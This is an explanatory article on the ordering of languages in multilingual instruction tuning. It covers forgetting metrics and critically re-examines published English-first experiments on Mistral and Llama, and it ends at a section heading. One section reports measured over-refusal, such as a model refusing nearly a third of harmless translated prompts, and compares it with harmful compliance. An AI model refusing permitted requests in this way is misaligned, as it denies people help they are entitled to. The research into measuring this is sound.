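# Language order and forgetting across languages in multilingual instruction tuning

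## Instruction tuning in several languages: schedules, forgetting and how they are measured

Multilingual instruction tuning trains a language model to follow instructions in more than one language. Developers can train on all the languages together, on English first and the others afterwards, or on one language at a time. The choice may affect how much of its English ability a model keeps, how well it performs in languages with little training data, and whether it still refuses dangerous requests in each language.

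In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably carry out requests. Given "List three uses for vinegar", it may write more requests of the same sort. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it learns to predict the response given the instruction. An instruct model is one that its developer has tuned this way, usually along with some training to refuse harmful requests.

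Most of the material for both steps is in English. Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, point out that raw text and labelled examples are both plentiful only in English and a few other languages. Languages with little text in the training data, such as Swahili or Basque, are called low-resource languages. Only about 5% of the pretraining text of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was multilingual. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, note that 113 of the 144 safety datasets in one survey were in English only. Hiring native speakers to write examples is slow and expensive. The obvious shortcut is to have a model translate English examples, but in safety work a well-aligned model is likely to refuse to translate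 a harmful prompt, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

### Schedules and their losses

A joint mixture combines shuffled examples from all the languages in one training run. An English-first schedule trains on English and then on the other languages. In practice, the English stage is often a released instruct model whose training data is private. An English-last schedule reverses the two stages. A developer can also train on one language at a time, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. Any schedule with more than one run is staged tuning.

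The difference between mixing and staging is easiest to see in what the training minimises. Let Lⱼ(θ) stand for the loss on language j: the average, over the training examples in that language, of the negative log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct response. A lower loss means better predictions. A joint mixture of n languages minimises

w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

where the weight wⱼ is normally the language's share of the examples. Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, use the version with equal weights, since their dataset has the same number of examples in each of 52 languages. Staged tuning breaks the sum up. Stage k begins at the weights θₖ₋₁ that the stage before it produced, and minimises its own loss and nothing else:

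θₖ = the result of minimising Lₖ(θ), starting from θₖ₋₁

If a stage covers several languages, Lₖ is itself a weighted sum over those languages.

Forgetting is a fall in the score on one language or skill after later training on something else. It can occur when a model is trained on English first and Hindi second, because the English data then affects the Hindi stage only through the starting weights. A change to the weights that helps Hindi slightly and ruins English lowers the Hindi loss, so training will make that change. In a joint mixture with a fair share of English, the same change would raise the total loss, so training would avoid it.

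It need not occur, though. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Call the English gradient g₁ and the Hindi gradient g₂. After one small step of size η on Hindi,

change in English loss ≈ −η (g₁ · g₂)

which is a special case of the first-order formula in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026). If the dot product g₁ · g₂ is positive, the English loss falls even though the model has seen no English. If it is negative, the English loss rises. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. The formula holds for a single small step. A real stage has hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients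 turn as the weights move, so a Hindi stage could begin by helping English and end by hurting it.

Languages have much in common that might keep the dot product positive. To follow the instruction "Summarise this letter in two sentences" in Hindi or English, a model has to recognise a request for a summary, pick out what matters and stop after two sentences. If the same weights do this in both languages, training in Hindi also trains the skill in English. But an update that makes Hindi words likelier after a Hindi instruction may also make them likelier after an English one. Riemer and colleagues observe that both effects depend on shared weights, since two tasks that used entirely separate weights could neither help nor damage each other. Cross-lingual transfer, meaning improvement in one language through training in another, therefore carries some risk of forgetting.

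*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) includes a small image experiment that isolates the effect of training order. They trained a network on 20 tasks, each with 1,000 handwritten digits rotated by an angle specific to that task. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 83% when examples from all the tasks were shuffled together and 53% when the tasks came in sequence. With five passes per task, shuffled training rose to 89% and sequential training fell to 43%, widening the gap from 30 points to 46. These gaps don't indicate the size of the effect in a language model, because the tasks involved digits rather than languages and the network started from random weights, without the common ground between tasks that pretraining may supply.

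### Scores after each stage

The same paper introduced the usual way of recording results. After every stage, the experimenter tests the model on every language, including those scheduled for later stages, and enters the scores in a grid, where R(k,j) is the score on language j after stage k. The experimenter then computes three quantities from the grid.

Forgetting of language j after stage k is the best score the model had on j after any earlier stage, minus its score now:

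F(k,j) = max R(l,j) over stages l before k, minus R(k,j)

This definition comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). Backward transfer is the final score on a language minus the score just after that language's own stage, R(T,j) − R(j,j), where T is the last stage, averaged over all the languages but the last. A negative value means that later stages lowered scores on average. Forward transfer measures how good the model already was at a language before that language's stage. It is R(j−1,j) minus a baseline, averaged over all the languages but the first. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the score of an untrained network as the baseline; for a pretrained language model, the natural counterpart is the score of the base model.

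All the numbers in this example are invented. A base model is tuned on English, then Hindi, then Swahili. The bottom row shows the result of tuning the base model on a mixture of the same data instead.

| Invented scores out of 100 | English | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| After the English stage | 60 | 35 | 18 |
| After the Hindi stage | 63 | 50 | 22 |
| After the Swahili stage | 54 | 44 | 40 |
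| Joint mixture | 58 | 50 | 42 |

English peaked at 63 and ended at 54, so its forgetting is 9 points. Hindi fell from 50 to 44, so its forgetting is 6, and the average is 7.5. Backward transfer is 54 − 60 = −6 for English and 44 − 50 = −6 for Hindi, so the average is also −6. Forward transfer is the gain over the base model before a language's own stage. Hindi rose from 15 to 35, a gain of 20, and Swahili rose from 10 to 22, a gain of 12, so the average is 16.

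English lost 9 points by the forgetting measure but 6 by backward transfer. The two differ because the Hindi stage first raised English from 60 to 63, and backward transfer is measured from 60 rather than from that peak. Chaudhry and colleagues make the same objection with an example in which accuracy on a first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. The loss is 0.3 from the peak but 0.2 by backward transfer, the older measure.

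Papers define forward transfer differently. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as the score on a task just after its own stage, minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. If a Hindi-only model in the example scored 47 and a Swahili-only model 41, forward transfer would be +3 for Hindi and −1 for Swahili, an average of +1, whereas the other definition gave 16. Khelli and colleagues report the average score on languages the model has not yet trained on, without subtracting a baseline, so their figure cannot be negative even if the earlier stages taught the model nothing useful for those languages.

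None of these quantities is a sound basis for choosing a schedule, because a joint mixture has only one stage and so by definition forgets nothing between stages. A fair comparison has to use final scores. In the example, the joint mixture averages 50 and the staged model 46. With other numbers, the staged model could easily finish ahead despite forgetting a lot of English, if the first stage raised English high enough. Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure of the opposite failing, intransigence, which is the inability to learn something new. They subtract the staged model's score on the newest task from the score of a jointly trained reference model, which here gives 42 − 40 = 2 points for Swahili. Swahili also comes last, so no later stage could have made the model forget it. With only one order, it is impossible to tell whether a language is hard to forget or just came late.

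### Replay, LoRA and DPO

Replay, one of three techniques used throughout the experiments, mixes a small share of earlier-stage data into a later stage. This restores the loss on the earlier data to the later training objective, with a small weight. Riemer and colleagues treat replay as an approximation of training on everything seen so far. If the earlier data is unavailable, the model from the earlier stage can generate a substitute. Aggarwal and colleagues use generated data equal to 5% and 10% of the later dataset.

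LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two smaller matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx (with a scaling constant on the second term) instead of W₀x. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the dimension A and B share) of 16, this means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The original weights don't change, but the model can still forget when it uses the added matrices, because BA can alter its output in every language.

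Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to favour the preferred response. It does not need a separate reward model to score responses. In refusal training, the preferred response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer.

### Refusals and how to count them

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests at one stage of training can also lose this behavior at a later stage. The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers; papers also call it the attack success rate or the violation rate. A model can score a perfect zero by refusing every request, so careful evaluations also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

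Neuwinger and colleagues measure harmful compliance and over-refusal on matched prompts. They cut the dangerous phrases out of a harmful request, translate the remaining template, and fill the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. On translated requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of the harmful versions but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with 13.7% of the harmful versions and refused 4.6% of the harmless ones. The rates for Qwen3.5-27B were 0.4% and 3.5%, so both can be low in the same model.

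Over-refusal figures are less reliable than they look, however. Human reviewers who checked a sample of these prompts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the apparent over-refusal is caution a person might share. OR-Bench, a widely used set of 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but are supposed to be benign, has the same problem. When Neuwinger and colleagues ran a judge model on it, the model classified around 20% of the prompts as harmful, which would put the ideal refusal rate well above zero. An earlier set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts, all written by hand, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

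A worse problem in low-resource languages is that a model that does not understand a prompt can look safe. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open instruct models in English and again in Somali, and sorted the replies into refused, complied and unclear. Aya-23-8B complied with 17 of the English requests and 4 of the Somali ones, so it looks safer in Somali if only harmful compliance is counted. But it refused 83 requests in English and only 5 in Somali. The other 91 Somali replies were unclear, a label that covers replies that were in the wrong language, off topic or nonsensical. When Dahir tried 50 harmless Somali prompts, Aya gave a helpful reply to 2% of them and refused 34%, which suggests that its low harmful compliance in Somali reflects a general failure to work in the language rather than refusal of harmful requests.

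Before-and-after comparisons can make improved language ability look like forgetting. If a later stage teaches the model Somali, harmful compliance in Somali may rise simply because the model can now answer, even if it is no less inclined to refuse. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that before any fine-tuning, their models usually complied less in other languages than in English. They acknowledge that some of the later increase in compliance could reflect better command of the language. Counting refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in each language partly addresses this problem, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses this method for that reason. It helps more to label unintelligible replies as a third category, separate from refusal and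 compliance.

### Isolating the effect of order

A difference between two schedules can be attributed to language order only if the total number of examples, the number of training steps, the starting model, the kind of instruction and the quality of the translations are the same in both, but few experiments keep all five constant.

The most common confound is the number of examples. The English-only training set of Krasnodębska and colleagues has 2,889 examples, while their balanced set, which covers twelve languages, has 34,668. Comparing the two can show whether the English data alone is enough, but not whether twelve languages beat one at equal size. Even equal counts can mislead a little, since the same sentence often takes more tokens in Hindi than in English. The number of training steps also matters, independently of the number of examples. In the rotated digits experiment, extra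 passes over the same data widened the gap between shuffled and sequential training from 30 points to 46. Staging also tends to restart the learning rate, so a staged model gets large updates again at the start of each stage.

Unlike a base model, a released instruct model has already had training, including on refusals, that nobody outside the developer can inspect. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, on identical data. After supervised training, the model that started from the base version scored 45.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the one that started from the instruct version scored 50.3%. So if an English-first model starts from a released instruct model and a model trained on a joint mixture starts from a base model, the two differ in more than language order.

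If the English stage consists of open-ended chat and the later stage consists of short exercises in other languages, English performance may drop mainly because the task changed, not the language. Aggarwal and colleagues center their account of forgetting on how closely the instructions in the two stages match.

Clumsy translations make both poor training data and poor tests. Hawkins and colleagues' design is a good model for dealing with this. They had a language model translate 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and trained on each version with the same LoRA settings. Native speakers then checked the translated test prompts and rewrote them where necessary. Their experiment varies the language and not the order, but a test of order could use the same method. However, machine translation into Irish is probably worse than into Spanish, and that difference still affects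 the training examples.

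## English first, then eleven languages: the two-phase experiments on Mistral and Llama

Aggarwal and colleagues at Microsoft tested an English-first schedule on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They posted a first version of the study in 2024 and published it in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. They mainly claim that a model keeps its English ability, and may even improve it, after a second stage of training in other languages, as long as both stages teach similar instructions. They also claim that training in two stages works better than training on a joint mixture of the same data. Their results support part of the claim about English. The claim about the mixture depends largely on one test with some very odd scores.

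In stage one, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a base model on one of two public English datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 short instructions with responses. OpenOrca imitates Orca, an unreleased dataset whose responses include detailed explanations. Stage two used a multilingual counterpart. MultiAlpaca was built by translating Alpaca's seed tasks (the hand-written examples from which a model generated the rest) into French, Arabic, German, Spanish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, and collecting responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Aggarwal and colleagues built OpenOrca's counterpart, MOpenOrca, themselves by translating 50,000 of its examples into the same eleven languages, for a total of 550,000. In other runs, they skipped stage one and started from the developers' own instruct models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every run updated all the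 weights, except those testing some of the remedies.

Five tests make up the English score, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- IFEval has 500 instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword three times.
- Alpaca Eval asks GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene.
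- XLSum asks for summaries of news articles.

The multilingual score averages four tests. In MLQA and XQuAD, the answer to each question is in a passage supplied with it. The other two are XLSum in six languages and Global MMLU, a translated MMLU.

### English before and after stage two

| Stage one | Stage two | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
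| Alpaca | MultiAlpaca | 0.343 | 0.371 | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| OpenOrca | MOpenOrca | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.356 |
| Released instruct model | MultiAlpaca | 0.449 | 0.332 | 0.372 | 0.178 |
| Released instruct model | MOpenOrca | 0.449 | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.138 |

With matched datasets, overall English performance did not fall. In the Alpaca runs, scores on all five tests rose for both models, though most rose only slightly. The OpenOrca result for Mistral is weaker evidence, because the small overall rise comes entirely from summarisation, which went from 0.02 to 0.12. The other four tests together fell from 0.504 to 0.487.

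These results are weak evidence that training in eleven languages improved the models' English. No control run had a second stage of the same length in English, so extra training steps alone might account for a gain of two or three hundredths. The quality of the responses also differs between the datasets. MultiAlpaca's come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and the original Alpaca's from an older OpenAI model, so stage two may have trained the models on better answers as well as new languages. The scores also come without any spread across repeated runs, so a rise from 0.407 to 0.413 can't be distinguished from noise.

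The instruct models' scores fell by far too much to be noise. Llama's IFEval score dropped from 0.735 to 0.182 after tuning on MultiAlpaca, below the 0.277 that the Llama base model reached after tuning on Alpaca alone. Mistral's Alpaca Eval score fell by more than half, from 0.35 to 0.15, and its HellaSwag score fell by about a third, from 0.641 to 0.416.

Mistral's loss in English at least came with a gain in other languages, as its multilingual average rose from 0.262 to 0.302. Llama's multilingual average fell from 0.405 to 0.301, with declines even in languages it had just been trained on in stage two. On XQuAD, its score fell from 0.795 to 0.580 in German, from 0.659 to 0.444 in Arabic and from 0.594 to 0.092 in Thai. It would be misleading to describe this general breakdown as a trade of English for other languages.

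Some of the Llama scores are also hard to believe. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 0.25. Llama scored 0.231 after the Alpaca stage and 0.242 after MultiAlpaca. But the same Alpaca-tuned model scored 0.53 on Global MMLU, which has the same kind of questions in translation. It can hardly have known the answers in other languages but not in English, so a fault in the run or in how its answers were extracted is more likely than missing knowledge. Other Llama runs scored much higher on MMLU, with 0.579 after OpenOrca and 0.598 after the joint mixture. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, oddly, started at chance on Global MMLU (0.25) and rose to 0.44 after MultiAlpaca, while nearly all its other abilities collapsed. Its English average falls even without MMLU, from about 0.38 to 0.16, but small differences between Llama runs are weak evidence.

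### Dissimilar data, or a better model to spoil?

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the contrast to how similar the data in the two phases is. Alpaca and MultiAlpaca were built from the same seed tasks, so the second phase largely repeats in new languages what the model has already learned, and the updates disturb the model less. The private data used to train the instruct models presumably taught different things in a different style. Aggarwal and colleagues introduce two measures to quantify this similarity.

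Dataset embedding similarity (DES) compares the data. It uses language-agnostic embeddings, which are vectors computed so that a sentence and its translation land close together. A comparison of two datasets then picks up what the texts are about more than which language they are in. The usual measure of closeness for two such vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

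which equals 1 when they point the same way. A higher DES means more similar datasets.

| Stage one data | Stage two data | DES | English result reported for Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | MOpenOrca | 0.953 | Kept |
| Alpaca | MultiAlpaca | 0.924 | Kept |
| Alpaca | MOpenOrca | 0.792 | None |
| OpenOrca | MultiAlpaca | 0.774 | None |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (stand-in) | MultiAlpaca | 0.746 | Lost |

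Mistral's instruction data is private, so to stand in for it in the last row, Aggarwal and colleagues used the instruct model's own responses to MT-Bench, a set of English test prompts. Part of the low score could therefore reflect a difference between benchmark prompts and Alpaca-style prompts, regardless of what Mistral's developers trained on.

The other measure, MPD, compares models by the difference between their parameters, so here a low score means the models are similar. The matched pairs had lower scores than the others, which agrees with the DES results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a run that damages a model usually also changes its weights a lot.

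Next they looked inside the models. They ran each model on the MT-Bench prompts and averaged the hidden activations (the vectors that each layer passes to the next) to get one vector of length d for each of the l layers. Stacked as rows, these form a matrix X. Subtracting the mean μ gives X̄ = X − μ, and the covariance matrix

Σ = X̄ᵀX̄ / (l − 1)

describes the directions in which the activations vary and by how much. The size of the representation shift is the norm of the difference between two such matrices, ‖Σ_after − Σ_before‖. On Mistral, following the instruct model with MultiAlpaca produced three to four times as much variation as following Alpaca with MultiAlpaca, most of it in the later layers. On Llama the gap was larger still and ran through the whole network. Plots of the activations in two dimensions showed the same thing. Activations from before and after stage two overlapped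 for matched data and formed separate clusters for the instruct models.

The abstract of the published version attributes the loss of English to this shift, but the measurements show only that the two occur together. Activations on English prompts would change in any model that became much worse at English, whether or not the shift caused the loss. The remedies described below reduced the shift, and some of them also restored part of the lost English ability. But replay trains the model on English again, which would reduce both the shift and the loss even if neither caused the other.

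A more basic difficulty is that the runs with dissimilar data also started from the best models. Mistral-7B-Instruct began at 0.449 in English and the Alpaca-tuned Mistral at 0.343. If a long stage of full fine-tuning simply moves a model towards the quality of its training data, MultiAlpaca would lower the instruct model's score and leave the Alpaca-tuned model's about the same, regardless of how similar the datasets were.

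The individual scores from the MultiAlpaca runs fit this rather well. After stage two, the Mistral that started as an instruct model scored 0.15 on Alpaca Eval, and the one that started with Alpaca scored 0.16. Their averages over IFEval, Alpaca Eval and MMLU were also nearly equal, at 0.382 and 0.376. HellaSwag was the exception, with scores of 0.416 and 0.616 respectively.

After tuning on MOpenOrca, the instruct model scored lower on every English test than the Mistral that had started with OpenOrca. On Alpaca Eval, it scored 0.06 against 0.32. The instruct model had started out stronger, so a higher starting point alone can't explain the final scores. The cause could be dissimilar instructions, a learning rate too high for a model that has already had a lot of tuning, or a conversation format that conflicts with the one the instruct model was trained on.

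The two pairs without results in the table above would help separate the effect of data similarity from that of the starting model. A model tuned on OpenOrca and then on MultiAlpaca has dissimilar data (0.774, close to the 0.746 of the instruct case) but doesn't start from a commercial instruct model. A drop in its English would suggest that dissimilar data is the cause, while no drop would point to the starting model. Aggarwal and colleagues had both datasets and the stage-one models, and they computed DES for the pair, but they report no such run. Without it, the similarity explanation is only plausible. It would also be premature to conclude that an instruct model is a bad starting point, since experiments on Basque have found that starting from one helps.

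### Two stages against one mixture

To compare staged training with joint training, they also tuned each base model on Alpaca and MultiAlpaca shuffled together, for about as many steps as the two stages combined. Because the data and starting weights were also the same, this is a better test of order than most. The staged models scored higher on the mean of the English and multilingual averages, by 0.355 to 0.325 on Mistral and 0.346 to 0.312 on Llama.

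Splitting the means apart changes the picture.

| Average | Mistral staged | Mistral mixture | Llama staged | Llama mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, five tests | 0.371 | 0.372 | 0.265 | 0.335 |
| English without MMLU | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Multilingual, four tests | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.427 | 0.289 |
| Multilingual without XQuAD | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.324 | 0.340 |

In English, the two schedules tie on Mistral, and the mixture leads on Llama. But that lead comes from MMLU, where the staged Llama scores an implausible 0.242, and it disappears when MMLU is excluded. The English results therefore give no good reason to prefer either schedule.

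The staged models lead only in the multilingual average, and that lead comes from XQuAD. If XQuAD is excluded, the mixture has the higher multilingual average on both Mistral and Llama. It also has the higher combined mean, about 0.335 to 0.310 on Mistral and 0.338 to 0.294 on Llama.

The mismatch between XQuAD and MLQA scores is a reason to drop the inconvenient test. The two tests measure almost the same skill, and XQuAD includes all six languages in the MLQA results, so a model should do about equally well on both. But the Llama mixture scored 0.480 on MLQA and 0.139 on XQuAD, and the Mistral mixture scored 0.406 and 0.217. The staged Mistral did better on XQuAD, scoring 0.602 there and 0.288 on MLQA. Knowledge of the languages is unlikely to explain these differences.

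The scoring rule may be to blame. Both tests use F1, which balances the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer (precision) against the share of the reference answer that the model produced (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "1912" and the model replies with a correct ten-word sentence containing it. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.1, so F1 is about 0.18. A model that has learned to give only the answer would score 1, although both replies are correct. If staged tuning made the models' answers to XQuAD's prompts shorter, it would produce a gap like the one in the table.

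The scores by language suggest the same thing. Stage two raised the Alpaca-tuned Mistral's XQuAD score by an average of 0.34 in the six test languages that MultiAlpaca contains and 0.28 in the five it lacks (Greek, Hindi, Romanian, Turkish and Chinese). The Greek score rose from 0.248 to 0.657. Some of the gain could be real cross-lingual transfer, but a change in how the model words its answers would also affect every language at once. Reading a hundred of the outputs would probably settle the matter.

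In the OpenOrca comparison, the staged models outscored the mixtures by 0.372 to 0.186 on Mistral and 0.366 to 0.217 on Llama. Yet the Mistral mixture's English average was 0.202, half the 0.407 that the same base model reached after OpenOrca alone. Adding the translations afterwards did not harm English, so it would be very strange if mixing them into the same run halved the score. A failed training run seems more likely than an effect of order. The per-language scores for these runs also contain at least one copying error, because Mistral and Llama have identical XQuAD scores, to three decimal places, in all eleven languages after MOpenOrca. The claim that two stages outperform the mixture appeared in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper but not in the published one.

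Training on English first also showed no overall advantage in another experiment. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From English to Second Language Mastery*, tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and a tenth of its translation into one other language, separately for Chinese, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Arabic. Across reading comprehension, factual questions and translation, models trained on both languages together averaged 36.28 out of 100, and those trained on English first averaged 35.39. Almost all of the difference comes from translation into English, where the mixed models scored 25.67 and the English-first models 20.64. The English-first models were slightly ahead in reading comprehension. Their second stage also included the English originals of the translated examples, so it replayed some of the English data.

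Wu and colleagues then added examples in which the model restates a foreign-language instruction in English, answers it in English, and finally answers in the target language. With this data the staged models beat the mixture by 37.54 to 35.77, reversing the earlier result, though on a single sample of the data. They did not measure how much English the models retained. Staged tuning was also faster, taking about 40 hours for all five languages compared with about 120 for mixed tuning, because the five staged models shared one English stage.

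The newest comparison favours mixing. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, to write out its reasoning in the language of the question. The data included about 1.7 million English reasoning examples, at most 5,000 translated ones in each of ten languages, and ordinary instructions in many more languages. Mixing all of it within every batch gave a better balance of accuracy and reasoning in the right language than training in sequence, and also beat merging the weights of separately trained models. The result may not carry over to Mistral and Llama, because teaching long reasoning differs from teaching short Alpaca answers and the data was far more skewed towards English. Still, these comparisons offer little support for a general advantage of training on English first.

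### English last

Aggarwal and colleagues also reversed the stages, training a base model on the multilingual data first and the English data second. They write that English in the second stage leads to a drastic drop in multilingual ability, but their scores from before and after that stage do not show such a drop.

| Order and model | English after stage one | English after stage two | Multilingual after stage one | Multilingual after stage two |
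|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAlpaca then Alpaca, Mistral | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| MultiAlpaca then Alpaca, Llama | 0.357 | 0.384 | 0.157 | 0.134 |
| MOpenOrca then OpenOrca, Mistral | 0.303 | 0.341 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
| MOpenOrca then OpenOrca, Llama | 0.342 | 0.368 | 0.047 | 0.000 |

Multilingual ability was already very low before the models saw any English instructions. The English stage then raised it slightly in both Mistral runs and lowered it in both Llama runs, with the largest fall being from 0.047 to zero on all three tests. "Drastic" fits only a comparison with the English-first models, which ended up much higher. The averages for the two orders are not directly comparable, because the reverse-order averages leave out Global MMLU and English summarisation. On the multilingual tests that both orders share, the Alpaca version of Mistral scored 0.317 with English first and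 0.116 with English last, while Llama scored 0.456 and 0.134.

English scores also depend on the order, but the better order differs between the two models. On the four shared tests, Mistral did better with English first (0.436 against 0.336) and Llama with English last (0.384 against 0.311). Much of Llama's difference again comes from MMLU, where it scored 0.540 with English last and near chance with English first.

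It is unclear why the models did so poorly after stage one. Mistral scored 0.122 on XQuAD after training only on MultiAlpaca, which covers six of the test's eleven languages, and 0.290 after training only on English Alpaca. The gap was much larger for Llama, which scored 0.058 after the multilingual data and 0.586 after the English data. Taken literally, these scores would mean that tuning a base model on eleven languages makes it worse at answering questions in those languages than tuning it only on English.

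A base model may need a separate English stage before it can benefit from multilingual instructions. That would be an important result in favour of English first, and it would also explain why the mixtures did so badly on XQuAD. But the same pattern would appear if models that started with MultiAlpaca gave long answers that lowered their F1 scores. Either way, these runs cannot show how much multilingual ability a final English stage destroys, because the models had so little before that stage.

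### Replay, layer freezing and LoRA

The remedies start from the released instruct models, where English performance fell most. In generated replay, the instruct model writes English responses to the English versions of the stage-two instructions. The idea follows from the similarity account. The examples link the two stages because their instructions resemble the new data and their responses are in the old model's style. Aggarwal and colleagues tried 5% and 10% doses of generated data and compared them with 10% English replay, which uses the dataset's original English responses.

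Layer freezing leaves some layers unchanged during stage two. One version froze ten randomly chosen layers, and another froze the ten that had changed most between the base model and the instruct model, on the theory that these hold most of what instruction tuning added. The experiments also included LoRA with a rank of 64.

Stage two uses MultiAlpaca. The averages below cover four English tests (without summarisation) and three multilingual tests (without Global MMLU). They are recalculated from the individual test scores because a few of the printed averages don't match those scores. For English replay on Mistral, for example, the printed average is 0.599, but the four English scores average 0.472.

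| Treatment | Mistral English | Mistral multilingual | Llama English | Llama multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no stage two | 0.529 | 0.203 | 0.437 | 0.456 |
| Stage two with no remedy | 0.390 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| 5% generated replay | 0.465 | 0.249 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| 10% generated replay | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.192 |
| 10% English replay | 0.472 | 0.218 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
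| Ten random layers frozen | 0.395 | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.303 |
| Ten most-changed layers frozen | 0.338 | 0.223 | 0.363 | 0.314 |
| LoRA | 0.419 | 0.283 | 0.178 | 0.007 |

On Mistral, 5% generated replay recovered about half of the lost English and kept nearly all of the multilingual gain. Doubling the replay recovered no more English and lost most of the multilingual gain. LoRA recovered less English but produced the best multilingual score of all. Freezing the layers that had changed most left English worse than applying no remedy.

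The Mistral scores for IFEval and MMLU are suspect, however, because they are identical in three separate runs: 0.540 with 5% generated replay, 0.567 with 10%, and 0.364 with the most-changed layers frozen. Two unrelated tests would not agree to three decimals that often, so one column presumably contains copies of the other. HellaSwag is a safer guide, and it recovered from 0.416 to 0.611 with 5% replay. Alpaca Eval, which had fallen from 0.35 to 0.15, reached only 0.17 with the best remedy. Replay seems to have restored the model's ability to pick the right option, but not the quality of its open-ended answers. That would make sense if the answers were drifting towards the standard of the stage-two data.

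Llama's results differed from Mistral's. Only English replay brought its English score close to the starting point, and much of that recovery came from an MMLU score of 0.603, far above the untouched instruct model's 0.340. A tenth of English data is unlikely to have taught the model that much, so it may have learned only to answer in a format the test could score. LoRA reduced the multilingual average to 0.007, a total failure. Training only small added matrices therefore doesn't always prevent damage, but since LoRA produced a gain on Mistral, so complete a collapse on Llama also suggests a problem with the settings.

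Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that generated replay works less well on Llama because its internal representations of English and other languages are further apart. They ran parallel sentences through both base models and found that the English activations formed a more separate cluster in Llama than in Mistral. This explanation fits the English losses poorly, since English replay data should protect English whether or not its effects spread to Thai. It would better explain weak multilingual gains, but 5% replay improved Llama's multilingual score.

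Replay also failed on Mistral when stage two used MOpenOrca. With no remedy, English averaged 0.376. Every form of replay lowered this, to 0.320 with 5% generated data, 0.324 with 10% generated data and 0.341 with English replay. LoRA now did best in English, at 0.469. Freezing the most-changed layers left English at 0.364 but raised the multilingual average from 0.173 to 0.282. Spectrum, a third way of choosing layers, froze the half whose weights had the highest signal-to-noise ratio and reached 0.431 in English and 0.225 in the other languages. So the remedy that worked best with one dataset was harmful with another on the same model, and a developer could not have predicted this from the DES scores. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2026) describes a finer method than freezing whole layers, which protects only the parameters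 most important to existing skills.

If English and multilingual ability count equally, nothing in the MultiAlpaca table beats leaving the instruct model alone. The untouched Mistral has a combined mean of 0.366, and the best remedy, 5% generated replay, reaches 0.357. The untouched Llama has a combined mean of 0.446, compared with 0.366 for English replay. A developer who badly needs the extra multilingual ability might still accept the loss in English on Mistral, but on Llama there was no extra ability to gain. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend testing an instruct model in the target languages before deciding whether to run a second stage.

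## Adding languages one at a time: sequences of up to 52 languages

Developers rarely have training data in every language at once. A company might launch a voice assistant in ten languages and collect examples in an eleventh a year later. Tuning the existing model on the new examples costs much less than starting again. If this happens repeatedly, the model goes through far more training stages than the two in Aggarwal and colleagues' English-first experiments. Khelli and colleagues trained a model on 52 languages in succession to see how much it would forget.

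### Fifty-two stages of slot filling

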